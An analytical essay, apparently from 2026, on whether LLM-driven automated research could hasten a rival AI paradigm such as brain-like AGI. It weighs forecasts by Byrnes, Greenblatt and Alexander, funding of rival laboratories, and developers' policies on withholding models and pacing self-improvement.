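Those stronger models seem to have similar weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports how six recent models did on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 17 points more, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

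Epoch mostly studies trends in AI, so these tasks provide little direct evidence about whether models can invent algorithms. But a model that rates its own work above better work would be bad at choosing which of 5,000 ideas to research for another month.

Agents can also choose their own research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models from different developers reviewed five papers that agents had written on questions they chose themselves. The two models' average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. Of the 20 reviews, 19 described the paper's main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. If these reviews are right, the agents chose safe questions and answered them competently, though AI reviewers may be poor judges of novelty.

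There is similar evidence from biology. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser restrictions. Anthropic found that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. An agent with that habit could spend years making small changes to the transformer and repeatedly report them as breakthroughs.

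### What carries over from mathematics

The best evidence against Byrnes's tool comparison comes from mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Patel traces LLMs' progress in the subject. In 2023, they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2026, an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute had offered a million dollars each. According to *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October, after an average of about three hours of heavy computing on each problem.

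Byrnes had himself used a Millennium Prize problem in *Foom & Doom 1* to answer the common objection that if a far more powerful paradigm existed, somebody would have found it by now. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had long carried a million-dollar prize, and still nobody had proved it. He added that the proof might turn out to be short and elegant, since many proofs look simple in hindsight but took a great deal of work to find. A simple core of intelligence could have stayed hidden in the same way.

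A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Byrnes had used the hypothesis as an example of how a valuable and possibly simple insight can escape everyone. The proof doesn't refute his answer, because it did escape people for more than a century and a half, but AI has now helped to find it. If the cortex's learning algorithm has escaped people in the same way, LLMs may be able to help find that too, and to contribute much more than a search engine or a programming library would.

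The comparison fails in two ways. First, Bernhard Riemann wrote down what needed proving in 1859, but nobody can yet write down a statement that the right theory of the cortex would prove. Second, a mathematician or a computer can check a finished proof line by line, whereas a learning algorithm that is correct but unfinished may look like a bad one. In the model above, $r$ is close to 1 for a correct proof, and the shadow evaluations suggest that it is far lower for agents doing open-ended AI research.

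Patel quotes a related warning from Toby Ord, who accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but finds "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Another of Byrnes's examples shows why this could matter. Researchers were confused about causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. They needed a better way to pose the problem rather than a proof of a famous conjecture, and the same may be true of the search for brain-like AGI.

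Patel replies that AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, so lacking it can't be much of a handicap. More importantly, Patel thinks AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new concept, such as a group or a coordinate grid, more than the answer to a random conjecture. AI companies want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they don't much care why it works. Deep learning has come a long way in fifteen years with little new theory. Patel therefore expects AI's strengths in mathematics, great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, to be useful in AI research. Patel now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

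### The transformer as a test case

Patel's main example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, has a half-finished essay explaining how someone could have invented it two years earlier. Before 2017, many researchers already knew about attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on the relevant parts of a long text, and had seen that it could help split training into pieces that run at the same time. A tireless searcher might therefore have combined these ideas sooner.

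Finding the transformer was harder than it looks in hindsight. In 2015, attention was one promising idea among many, and a searcher would also have had to try a huge number of combinations that failed. But agents are good at trying many combinations, and each one would have had a clear test. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, reported that it beat the best existing systems at machine translation, so an agent optimizing only for translation scores could have noticed that the design was promising.

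A brain-like algorithm would be a bigger step than the transformer, which changed the architecture but was still trained in the same basic way, by measuring errors and adjusting weights to reduce them. On the scale of four distances used for LLM-driven searches, the transformer lies between a new component and a new paradigm. The example is therefore good evidence that automated research could find another advance like the transformer, but weaker evidence that it could find whatever algorithm the cortex uses.

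Still, a gain of two years would matter for the acceleration objection, which depends on a rival paradigm arriving sooner, even if people would eventually have found it themselves.

### Whether a brain-like algorithm would show early promise

Byrnes gives a reason to expect that automated research will have no early score to improve. A brain-like system doesn't get a head start from imitating human text, so he thinks most of the work comes before the new paradigm looks relevant at all. He expects brain-like systems to be obscure and unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence. Researchers have simulated some existing theories of the cortex, and he describes the results as toy models with no practical use.

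Neural networks, the approach from which every LLM today descends, once looked like a dead end. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early network that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections, in the late 1950s. By 1971 the field had turned to programs with hand-coded rules, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news publication Transformer. An automated search that ran in 1971 and kept whatever scored best would probably have discarded neural networks, because they needed far more computing power than anyone had.

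Brain-like AGI might not have that problem. Byrnes guesses that training it from scratch would take a thousandth of the computing power developers were using for LLMs in 2022, and perhaps a couple of weeks. Google's PaLM, one of the largest LLMs of that year, took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A GPU that does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need about 1,700 hours to do a thousandth of that, which would cost about $3,500 at $2 an hour. If Byrnes is right, an agent wouldn't need an early sign that a candidate algorithm was promising, because it could train the system fully and see whether it worked, much as it can write out a whole proof and check it.

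This is hard to reconcile with his tool comparison. The easier the final test is to run, the better the odds for a searcher that has mediocre judgement but can keep trying indefinitely. His best defence is probably that a candidate with one part missing might fail as completely as one with every part wrong, in which case thousands of easy tests would all score zero without showing which candidates were close. Mathematicians avoid this problem by proving smaller results along the way, each of which somebody can check.

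Researchers could score an algorithm by how little experience it needs to learn a new game, rather than by how well it eventually plays. Byrnes mentions that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but that an untrained LLM without any language in its data never would. If a group of simulated learners started to invent even a crude grammar, that would be a striking early sign of a new paradigm, although nobody knows how small a system could do it.

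Kasenberg and colleagues used a different kind of score, rating learning programs by how well they predicted the choices of people and animals. A program could therefore score well without being useful for anything. In principle, theories of the cortex could be rated the same way, by how well they predict recordings of neurons. Helm-Burger's hints in the existing data would be useful here. But many wrong theories might fit the recordings, just as very different cognitive models can predict the same choices in a simple experiment.

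People can also supply the judgement that agents lack. Transformer reports that some prominent researchers have left frontier AI companies to build alternatives to LLMs, including systems based on world models and on pure reinforcement learning. A human team with a strong hunch can persist through two years of bad results and leave the coding and experiments to agents. LLMs would then be tools, as Byrnes expects, but they would still speed up the discovery.

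### Inside the paradigm or beyond it

Early in 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball described two ways that automated research could go, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. In the first, it makes AI improve faster within the familiar paradigm. Ball compares this to a Bugatti passing at 200 miles an hour, followed by another at 300. The difference is enormous to anyone who knows about cars, but a bystander may hardly notice it. In the other scenario, the second Bugatti has taught itself to fly, and its supposed drivers can explain how but didn't do the work. Ball says nobody knows which scenario is right.

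Sceptics point to diminishing returns. As Ball describes it, ten times as much computing power might take a model from 90% reliability to 99%, and the next tenfold increase only to 99.9%. Optimists answer that many easy improvements remain in how efficiently models learn. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put these gains at about fourfold a year for a single company, even when people do the research. But these gains improve the existing paradigm, and AI could multiply them several times over without discovering a new one, such as how the cortex learns.

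Most of the evidence from 2026 also fits the comparison to a faster car. Agents do engineering well and solve hard problems that someone has stated precisely. When they have to decide what to pursue, they give up on good ideas early and mistake small variations for new ideas. Byrnes is therefore roughly right about what LLMs contribute to the search for a new paradigm today, although comparing them to PyTorch understates their abilities, since they helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. His prediction that they will never become researchers is much less well supported. LLMs were failing at addition three years before that proof, and an obvious next step for developers is to train models to judge research.

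Ball's flying car need not be a rival paradigm, either. An automated researcher at an LLM company could change how its successors learn so thoroughly that "LLM" no longer describes them, without anyone setting out to replace LLMs. Ball expects the leading companies to have hundreds of thousands of automated workers within a year or two, all working solely to make themselves smarter. Such workers would study the cortex only if that seemed the quickest way to build a better model.

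## Who directs automated research, and towards what

Whoever pays to run automated researchers decides what they work on. At present, the companies that sell LLMs have the most of these agents and the chips to run them. How much help a rival paradigm gets from them depends on what those companies use their agents for and how much automated research outsiders can buy.

### Why the leading companies stay with language models

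In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that new paradigms have mattered in AI because they let scaling continue. When an older design stopped improving with more computing power, a newer one replaced it. LLMs still improve with scale, so the leading companies don't need a replacement and won't risk pursuing one. If LLMs ever stop improving with scale, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while the companies try out proposals they already have, and then progress resuming from where it left off.

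"Won't risk" is a little too strong. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 to build large models that simulate the world. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein 2026), by one of the company's researchers, lists paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, better coordination between agents and recursive self-improvement. A company that size can fund a few side bets cheaply, but Alexander is surely right about where most of the money goes.

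Small improvements to an LLM bring immediate returns. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If a training run costs, say, $500 million, a 1% saving is worth $5 million and involves almost no risk. An idea with a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to a new paradigm (the invented figure used earlier for agents' ideas) would have the same expected value only if that paradigm were worth $100 billion. A successor to LLMs might well be worth more than that, but few managers want to justify thousands of failed attempts. Benchmarks add to the pressure to improve LLMs, because companies compete over a few points on the same tests and an unfinished design would score far lower.

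Chips and software favour LLMs too. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whatever its other merits. Transformers suit GPUs very well because they mostly multiply large matrices, which GPUs do extremely fast, and because programmers have spent years writing GPU kernels for transformers. A design that needs many small steps that must run one after another would leave most of a GPU idle. In 2024 a start-up called Etched announced a chip that can run only transformers.

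LLMs weaken the software half of this lock-in, since coding agents can now write fast kernels in days. Chips are harder to replace, because a new one takes years to design and manufacture. But a brain-like algorithm might not need its own chip. If Byrnes's guess about training costs is right, one training run would use about $3,500 of GPU time, or about $350,000 if the algorithm wasted 99% of the GPUs' computing power. Hardware lock-in is therefore a serious obstacle only for rivals that need roughly as much compute as LLMs do.

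### If language models hit a wall

Alexander's argument seems to favour the LLM-first side, since it implies that the biggest companies won't pursue rival paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs plateau, though, the same argument strengthens the acceleration objection.

In the earlier race model with a plateau after four years, the rival arrives after 9.3 years if nobody changes fields. If the LLM companies instead spend six months in confusion after the plateau and then raise the rival's research effort tenfold, it arrives after 5.0 years. A push that makes LLM progress 1.5 times faster brings this forward to 3.7 years, because LLMs plateau sooner and the companies switch sooner. The push shortens the time to prepare by fifteen months, compared with seven months if nobody switches.

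The tenfold estimate is generous, because ten times as many people rarely do ten times as much work. The bigger uncertainty is whether a good proposal would be available. If the leading companies have neglected rival paradigms, people elsewhere will have to produce most of the proposals, with much less money. LLM assistants could help them even without discovering anything, because a small group only has to develop its idea far enough for a company with a large data centre to see that it is worth trying.

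### Cheap labour and long shots

Automated labour changes which ideas people can afford to test. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent had $3,000 of model use for a six-day project. If a human researcher costs $100,000 for the months it takes to try one strange idea, and the experiments need $2,000 of computing, the attempt costs $102,000 with the human and $5,000 with such an agent. The same budget then pays for about twenty times as many attempts. If the experiments need $1 million of computing, the agent makes each attempt only about 9% cheaper.

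The savings are therefore largest where experiments are cheap, as in much of the work on brain-like learning algorithms.

A shortage of chips could either hold back or help the paradigms that compete with LLMs. A GPU that is testing a long shot can't also test an LLM improvement, which is a reason to turn down the long shot. But a company might have far more automated researchers than it has chips for their experiments. The spare researchers could then do useful work only on problems whose experiments need little compute, and some of those problems belong to rival paradigms. METR saw no convincing sign that Anthropic would run short of chips for experiments within a year, so such a shortage may not come soon.

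Agents still give up on promising ideas too early, so a company that assigned them 5,000 long-shot ideas would probably get discouraging reports on all of them. For now, agents are more useful to people who are already convinced of an idea and would otherwise run out of money before it worked.

### The laboratories betting against language models

Several such people are now well funded. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, has left to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding) in European history, according to Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

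Six more people have since joined Ineffable as cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind. One is Junhyuk Oh, who led the *Nature* study in which a meta-network discovered its own learning rule. He will run reinforcement learning at the company. Ineffable's announcements so far have mostly been about people, money and chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, which are ordinary chips.

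Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and set up AMI Labs. The company has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun thinks LLMs are a dead end, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated this view at a conference in July.

LeCun's alternative starts from JEPA, or Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A system that predicts a video pixel by pixel has to predict irrelevant details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. JEPA compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. LeCun wants to pair it with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. Transformer describes an early result from Meta, in which a robot running a version of JEPA moved unfamiliar objects on command.

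AMI's longer-term goal is to build a model that predicts the result of each possible action, in office work as well as in the physical world. An agent that planned with such a model would be very similar to model-based reinforcement learning agents, which, according to the LLM-first argument, are the more dangerous alternative to LLMs.

AMI doesn't seem close to that goal. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May gave JEPA's training target some theoretical support but also showed that current models are brittle. In September, co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* (roughly, "Billions chase 'spatial intelligence'").

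Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has raised much more than either and revealed less. Sutskever believes that the years of simply scaling up are over and that AI has returned to an "age of research". But Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that SSI might be using its $7 billion to build another language model. SSI may therefore not be working on a rival paradigm, even though its founder is a critic of scaling.

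Other start-ups build systems that predict the physical world:

- World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has released Marble, a model that generates three-dimensional environments people can explore. Okaz mentions possible uses in games, visual effects and robotics.
- Odyssey, which develops models that simulate the physical world, raised €267 million in June, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026).
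- Accelerated Understanding has replaced the transformer with neural operators, networks suited to quantities that vary over space and time. Its model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about 5 million times what the leading LLMs typically accept, according to NDTV's *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model*.

A model that predicts the weather has no goals, so it isn't dangerous in the way a long-term planner might be, but it could still serve as one of the main parts of a planner. A team with a good enough world model would only need to add a reward function and a way to search for plans, although making those parts work together across every kind of task is a large problem.

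### Whether the language-model boom starves rivals or feeds them

Much of the money for these laboratories comes from companies that profit from LLMs. Amazon, which rents out data centres, invested in Odyssey alongside the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips. Nvidia has also invested in SSI, and Nvidia's next generation of chips will increase SSI's computing power tenfold, according to NVIDIA (2026). These investors earn money whichever paradigm wins, provided it needs chips, so they have little reason to protect LLMs.

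The founding of Accelerated Understanding suggests that good researchers are scarcer than money. Before the company launched, an investor offered its founders, Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik, a leading role in Project Prometheus, a venture backed by Jeff Bezos. They declined, although the offer letter outlined more than $2 billion in capital and they could have had a 35% stake. Prometheus raised $12 billion without them in June, NDTV reports. If rivals are short of people rather than money, assistants that let each researcher do more would be especially useful to them.

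LLM research also competes for those people. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end. His move to "physical AI" is a gain for rivals, but it came after he had spent most of a decade on LLMs. Other researchers will have spent the same years on LLMs and stayed. The boom also raises salaries and chip prices for everyone, which hurts a university group far more than a start-up with a billion dollars.

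Rival paradigms could easily have a smaller share of AI research than they had ten years ago and still get more research in total, and the total determines when a rival arrives. In the version of the race where LLMs were half a year ahead, the rival needed 22% more research effort to overtake them, or 83% more if the same push also made LLMs progress 1.5 times faster. Ineffable and AMI have together raised more than $2 billion since LeCun left Meta. That money could plausibly increase serious work on agents that learn from experience by more than 22%.

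But some of this research would have gone ahead anyway. LeCun was working on JEPA at Meta, and Silver had been doing reinforcement learning at DeepMind since before LLMs existed. A further push on LLMs would also add less than the whole boom did, since investors already know that AI can make money. The boom probably gives rival paradigms more resources than it takes from them, but the extra funding alone seems unlikely to change the order in which paradigms arrive unless LLMs disappoint. Investors would then have a strong reason to move their money, and LLM researchers would have a strong reason to follow.

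### What language-model developers can withhold

LLM companies could try to keep their research tools from rivals. They have begun to withhold some things, mostly for reasons unrelated to rival paradigms.

The most direct measure is to keep the strongest models inside the company. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. That article summarizes Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Anthropic has already paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

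If outsiders could never get better models than today's, a rival would take much longer to arrive. In the race model, it would arrive after 15.6 years instead of 7.0 if its researchers' tools stopped improving two years from now.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, prevent this as long as they keep improving. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

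Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Nobody has measured the gap in how much the models help with AI research.

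In the race model, having to use open-weight models that are always three months behind delays rivals by slightly less than three months, and a six-month lag delays them by about five and a half months. These delays could change the order in a very close race, but the rivals' research would still speed up at the same rate.

The real delay could be longer. Raschka points out that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything, so the gap between open models and the companies' best internal models is wider. Developers of open-weight models may also learn from the outputs of proprietary models, which they couldn't do if companies stopped releasing those models. The largest open models are also expensive to run. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, which would cost about $1.1 million a year at $2 an hour per chip. Ineffable could easily afford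 that, but a university group would probably have to rent access or use a weaker model.

A company can also hide what it has learned about automating research. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by calling the details commercially sensitive. He also said they might help competitors go faster, which assumes that at least some of the speed-up would transfer to them.

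A rival paradigm would lose most if Anthropic had redacted a better way to organise a thousand research agents. Such a method would help almost any field, so hiding it might delay a rival by months. But methods like this are hard to keep secret when researchers change jobs as often as they do now. The four people who went from Google DeepMind to Ineffable took their experience with them, which redaction can't prevent. Outsiders can also use their own agents to test which ways of organising research work best.

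Under its third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Dario Amodei introduced the rule as an experiment. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as part of "speed limits" on self-improvement.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

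A waiting period slows a rival only indirectly, by delaying the LLMs that help build it. If those LLMs always came two weeks late, the rival would arrive about 13 days later in the race model. LLM progress would be delayed at least as much, and perhaps more, because the wait applies each time one LLM helps build the next. So the rule gives everyone slightly longer to prepare but doesn't help LLMs arrive first.

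The rule also leaves gaps for research on rival paradigms. It exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. Someone hoping to replace LLMs with a safer paradigm could sincerely describe the project as safety research. Amodei's proposed law, as Lifland quotes it, would restrict using new models to improve "future frontier AI models". A brain-like system that couldn't yet do anything impressive might not count as a frontier model, and the restriction would then miss the early research that matters most.

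Some people would go further and limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The AI Futures Project prefers such caps to rules based on each model's abilities. Caps would hold back large LLM experiments most. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI needs very little computing power, a cap might push researchers towards it, unless the cap also covered the chips that run their automated assistants.

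Keeping models and methods secret leaves the best automated researchers under the LLM companies' control, which makes those companies' plans more important. If Alexander is right, they will keep their agents working on LLMs as long as scaling keeps improving them, and move the agents to a rival paradigm within months after it stops. A 60-to-90-day wait might delay that move slightly but wouldn't prevent it.

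## How far a new paradigm would have to go after its discovery

Whoever discovers a learning algorithm better than an LLM's will still have to develop it into a superintelligence. For example, a rival algorithm might appear in 2029, when an LLM-based superintelligence is due in 2031. The rival would reach superintelligence first if it needed six more months of work, but years later than LLMs if it needed ten more years.

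### Byrnes's estimate

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that getting from a new paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He thinks this would happen within two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-based agents making the same progress, which Byrnes estimates takes millions of person-years in that scenario.

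Byrnes's main reason for the low figure is the cortex, which he takes as proof that a better learning algorithm exists. He argues that this algorithm can't be very complicated, because the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees split. People with that one design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without further changes to it. A person can learn industrial design without anyone first doing a research project on their brain. Byrnes expects the same of brain-like AGI, so his figure leaves out most of the work that LLM developers do to make their systems good at one task after another.

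He also thinks the hard part comes early, because a brain-like system gets no head start from human text. An algorithm that can reach human level from scratch, as AlphaZero did, should be able to keep improving with more training and a little more research. Its developers could also make it bigger, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned.

Byrnes challenges people who expect slower progress to say what would cause the delay. The obstacle would have to let a system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one that would. Researchers stuck on a detail could look for help in about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would make much more sense once somebody understood the basic algorithm.

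Byrnes's estimate of computing power is just as low. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could run a human-level system at human speed and even train it from scratch, though training might take many months. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100 data-centre GPUs. At $2 an hour per GPU, a two-week training run would cost about $6,700. His comparison with the LLMs of 2022 gives about $28,000 if the LLM is GPT-4, his own example, instead of Google's PaLM. A start-up could easily afford either sum. He therefore expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew how.

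Byrnes doesn't defend the computing estimate in the essay, and says it comes largely from his opinions about what the brain computes. One commenter also disputed that the cortex is as strong evidence as Byrnes thinks. The commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The commenter also pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well as it does. Perhaps the cortex and today's neural networks learn in similar ways, and scale matters more than design. But LLMs need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the brain must be doing something they don't.

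### Dividing thirty person-years

Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. If 1,000 automated researchers were as good as people and could divide the same research perfectly, each would have 0.03 years of work, or about 11 days.

Research doesn't divide that well, because people often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose $N$ researchers share $W$ person-years of work, and $n$ experiments, each lasting a time $d$, have to run one after another. A simple estimate of the total time is

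$$T = \frac{W}{N} + nd$$

If ten two-week training runs have to happen in sequence, they add 140 days to the 11, and the project takes about five months. Doubling the number of researchers would save less than six days, while halving the length of a training run would save ten weeks. Byrnes's upper limit of two years allows about fifty such runs in a row.

The researchers would also need chips. If each of the 1,000 wanted to train a system on ten H100s at the same time, they would need 10,000 H100s, which would cost $480,000 a day. A company with a billion dollars could pay that for five months, while a university group could afford only a smaller number of experiments.

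By Byrnes's figures, LLM assistants could save at most two years after the discovery. Most of the wait for a rival paradigm comes before then, so LLMs would speed up its arrival mainly by helping someone find the algorithm sooner.

If the remaining work were 2 million person-years, LLMs would matter far more. A thousand automated researchers would need 2,000 years to do it, and a million would need two. A rival with that much left to do would depend almost completely on automated labour, but LLM developers would control most of that labour and would probably have less work left. So a rival with further to go gains more from LLMs but is less likely to overtake them.

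### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt gave the most detailed reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He agrees that there is a lot of room above human level, and his argument doesn't require LLMs to reach superintelligence. But he expects the first working version of a new paradigm to be bad.

Greenblatt argues that before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will have a much less efficient version of the same algorithm, which companies with big data centres can run. He expects this version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before the gaming-GPU version exists. This also answers Byrnes's question about what would cause the delay. An early system might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best experts, and researchers would need a while to close that gap.

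Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core implies quick progress either. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but it still took years of research to get from the basic idea to today's models. The brain looks much more complicated to him. In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes disputes the comparison. He thinks people exaggerate how much LLMs owe to a long series of algorithmic improvements. He attributes the improvements that did occur to LLMs' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power, which he thinks a brain-like system wouldn't share.

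Byrnes and Greenblatt also draw different lessons from board games. Byrnes cites AlphaZero as a system that quickly passed human level. Greenblatt points out that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to go from ordinary to champion level, and that programs using imitation and human rules of thumb were already quite good at Go. He estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for every tenfold increase in computing power. Going from skilled play, 2 standard deviations above the median, to strongly superhuman play, 7.5 above, would then take 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

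Greenblatt expects general AI systems to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when they are near the level of the best humans. The same climb would then require

$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much computing power, or an equivalent improvement in the algorithm.

Whether that would slow anyone down depends on what the first human-level version costs. If Byrnes is right and a training run costs $28,000, a run 38,000 times as large would cost about $1.1 billion, which a leading company could pay immediately. The first version would cost more if it were as inefficient as Greenblatt expects. A commenter in the same discussion put a human lifetime of computing at roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or $200,000, so a system a thousand times less efficient would cost $200 million to train. A run 38,000 times as large would then cost $7.6 trillion, and the developers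 would have to spend years improving the algorithm instead. Byrnes and Greenblatt could therefore agree about how far a new paradigm would have to go after its first human-level version and still disagree about how quickly it would get there, because they expect that version to cost such different amounts.

Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably has many separate parts. Evolution works in small steps and keeps the ones that help, so each part should have been useful when it appeared. If there are, say, 20 important innovations, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI and then spend a long time looking for the rest. Someone else replied that people don't have to copy the parts in the order they evolved. A modern steam engine descends from cruder engines that worked, but a person who takes one apart and copies it piece by piece may not have a working engine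 until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes answered that an incomplete brain-like system wouldn't do anything impressive that LLMs can't already do, so its developers would still be at the stage before his 30 person-years begin. This defends his estimate by counting from a later point. The new paradigm wouldn't arrive any sooner, because the missing parts take just as long to build whether or not the early results are impressive, but everyone else would have less warning. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before the developers have finished testing the new system, let alone sold it.

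Byrnes suggested that LLMs are like the Go programs before AlphaGo, and that the new paradigm is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that this comparison suggests LLMs would first automate a large share of human work, and a new kind of system would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using an enormous amount of computing power. He contrasted this with Byrnes's story, in which a small group surprises the world with a few GPUs.

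Greenblatt expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade, so the two ranges overlap. Greenblatt's range seems better supported, because no AI system with abilities as broad as an LLM's has gone from its first impressive results to superhuman ability on 30 person-years of work, and developers with large data centres have good reason to use an inefficient version while they wait for a better one. But a few years is short enough for a new paradigm to overtake LLMs if LLMs are slow to reach superintelligence.

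### How soon the discovery might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates that the next advance as revolutionary as the transformer is about nine years away. He bases this on the transformer's age, nine years, and Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something's expected remaining life is about as long as its life so far. He also gives such an advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

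To see where the 25% comes from, suppose that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last advance and the next one. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap, in which case the remaining wait is at most a third of the time that has already passed. In general, if the last advance is $a$ years old, the chance that a comparable one arrives within $t$ years is

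$$P = \frac{t}{t+a}$$

With $a = 9$ and $t = 3$, this gives 3/12, or 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so $a = 16$, which gives a 25% chance of something equally important within a little over five years. He points out that many people who expect LLMs to reach AGI also think it will take about that long, so needing a new paradigm isn't a reason to stop worrying.

The estimate depends heavily on which past advance brain-like AGI is compared to. If it would be as big a step as the multi-layer perceptron, which Alexander dates to 1967, then $a = 59$ and the chance of finding it within five years is only 8%. Alexander uses more recent dates because he expects AGI to keep using neural networks and probably deep learning.

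Alexander's list of landmarks provides only a limited test of the rule. The rule is bound to be right on average, because a randomly chosen moment falls in the last quarter of a gap 25% of the time, however long the gap is. There is very little evidence about how well it works nine years after an advance, which is what matters now. Someone who applied it in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected the next landmark around 1985, but the next one on the list came in 2010. The gaps since then have been seven, five and two years.

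Another way to use the list is to count the landmarks so far and assume that they arrive at a constant average rate. Neural networks date from the 1950s, so the count starts in 1958.

| Landmarks counted | Number and period | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the list after neural networks | 5 in 68 years | 20% |
| Only the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer | 3 in 68 years | 12% |
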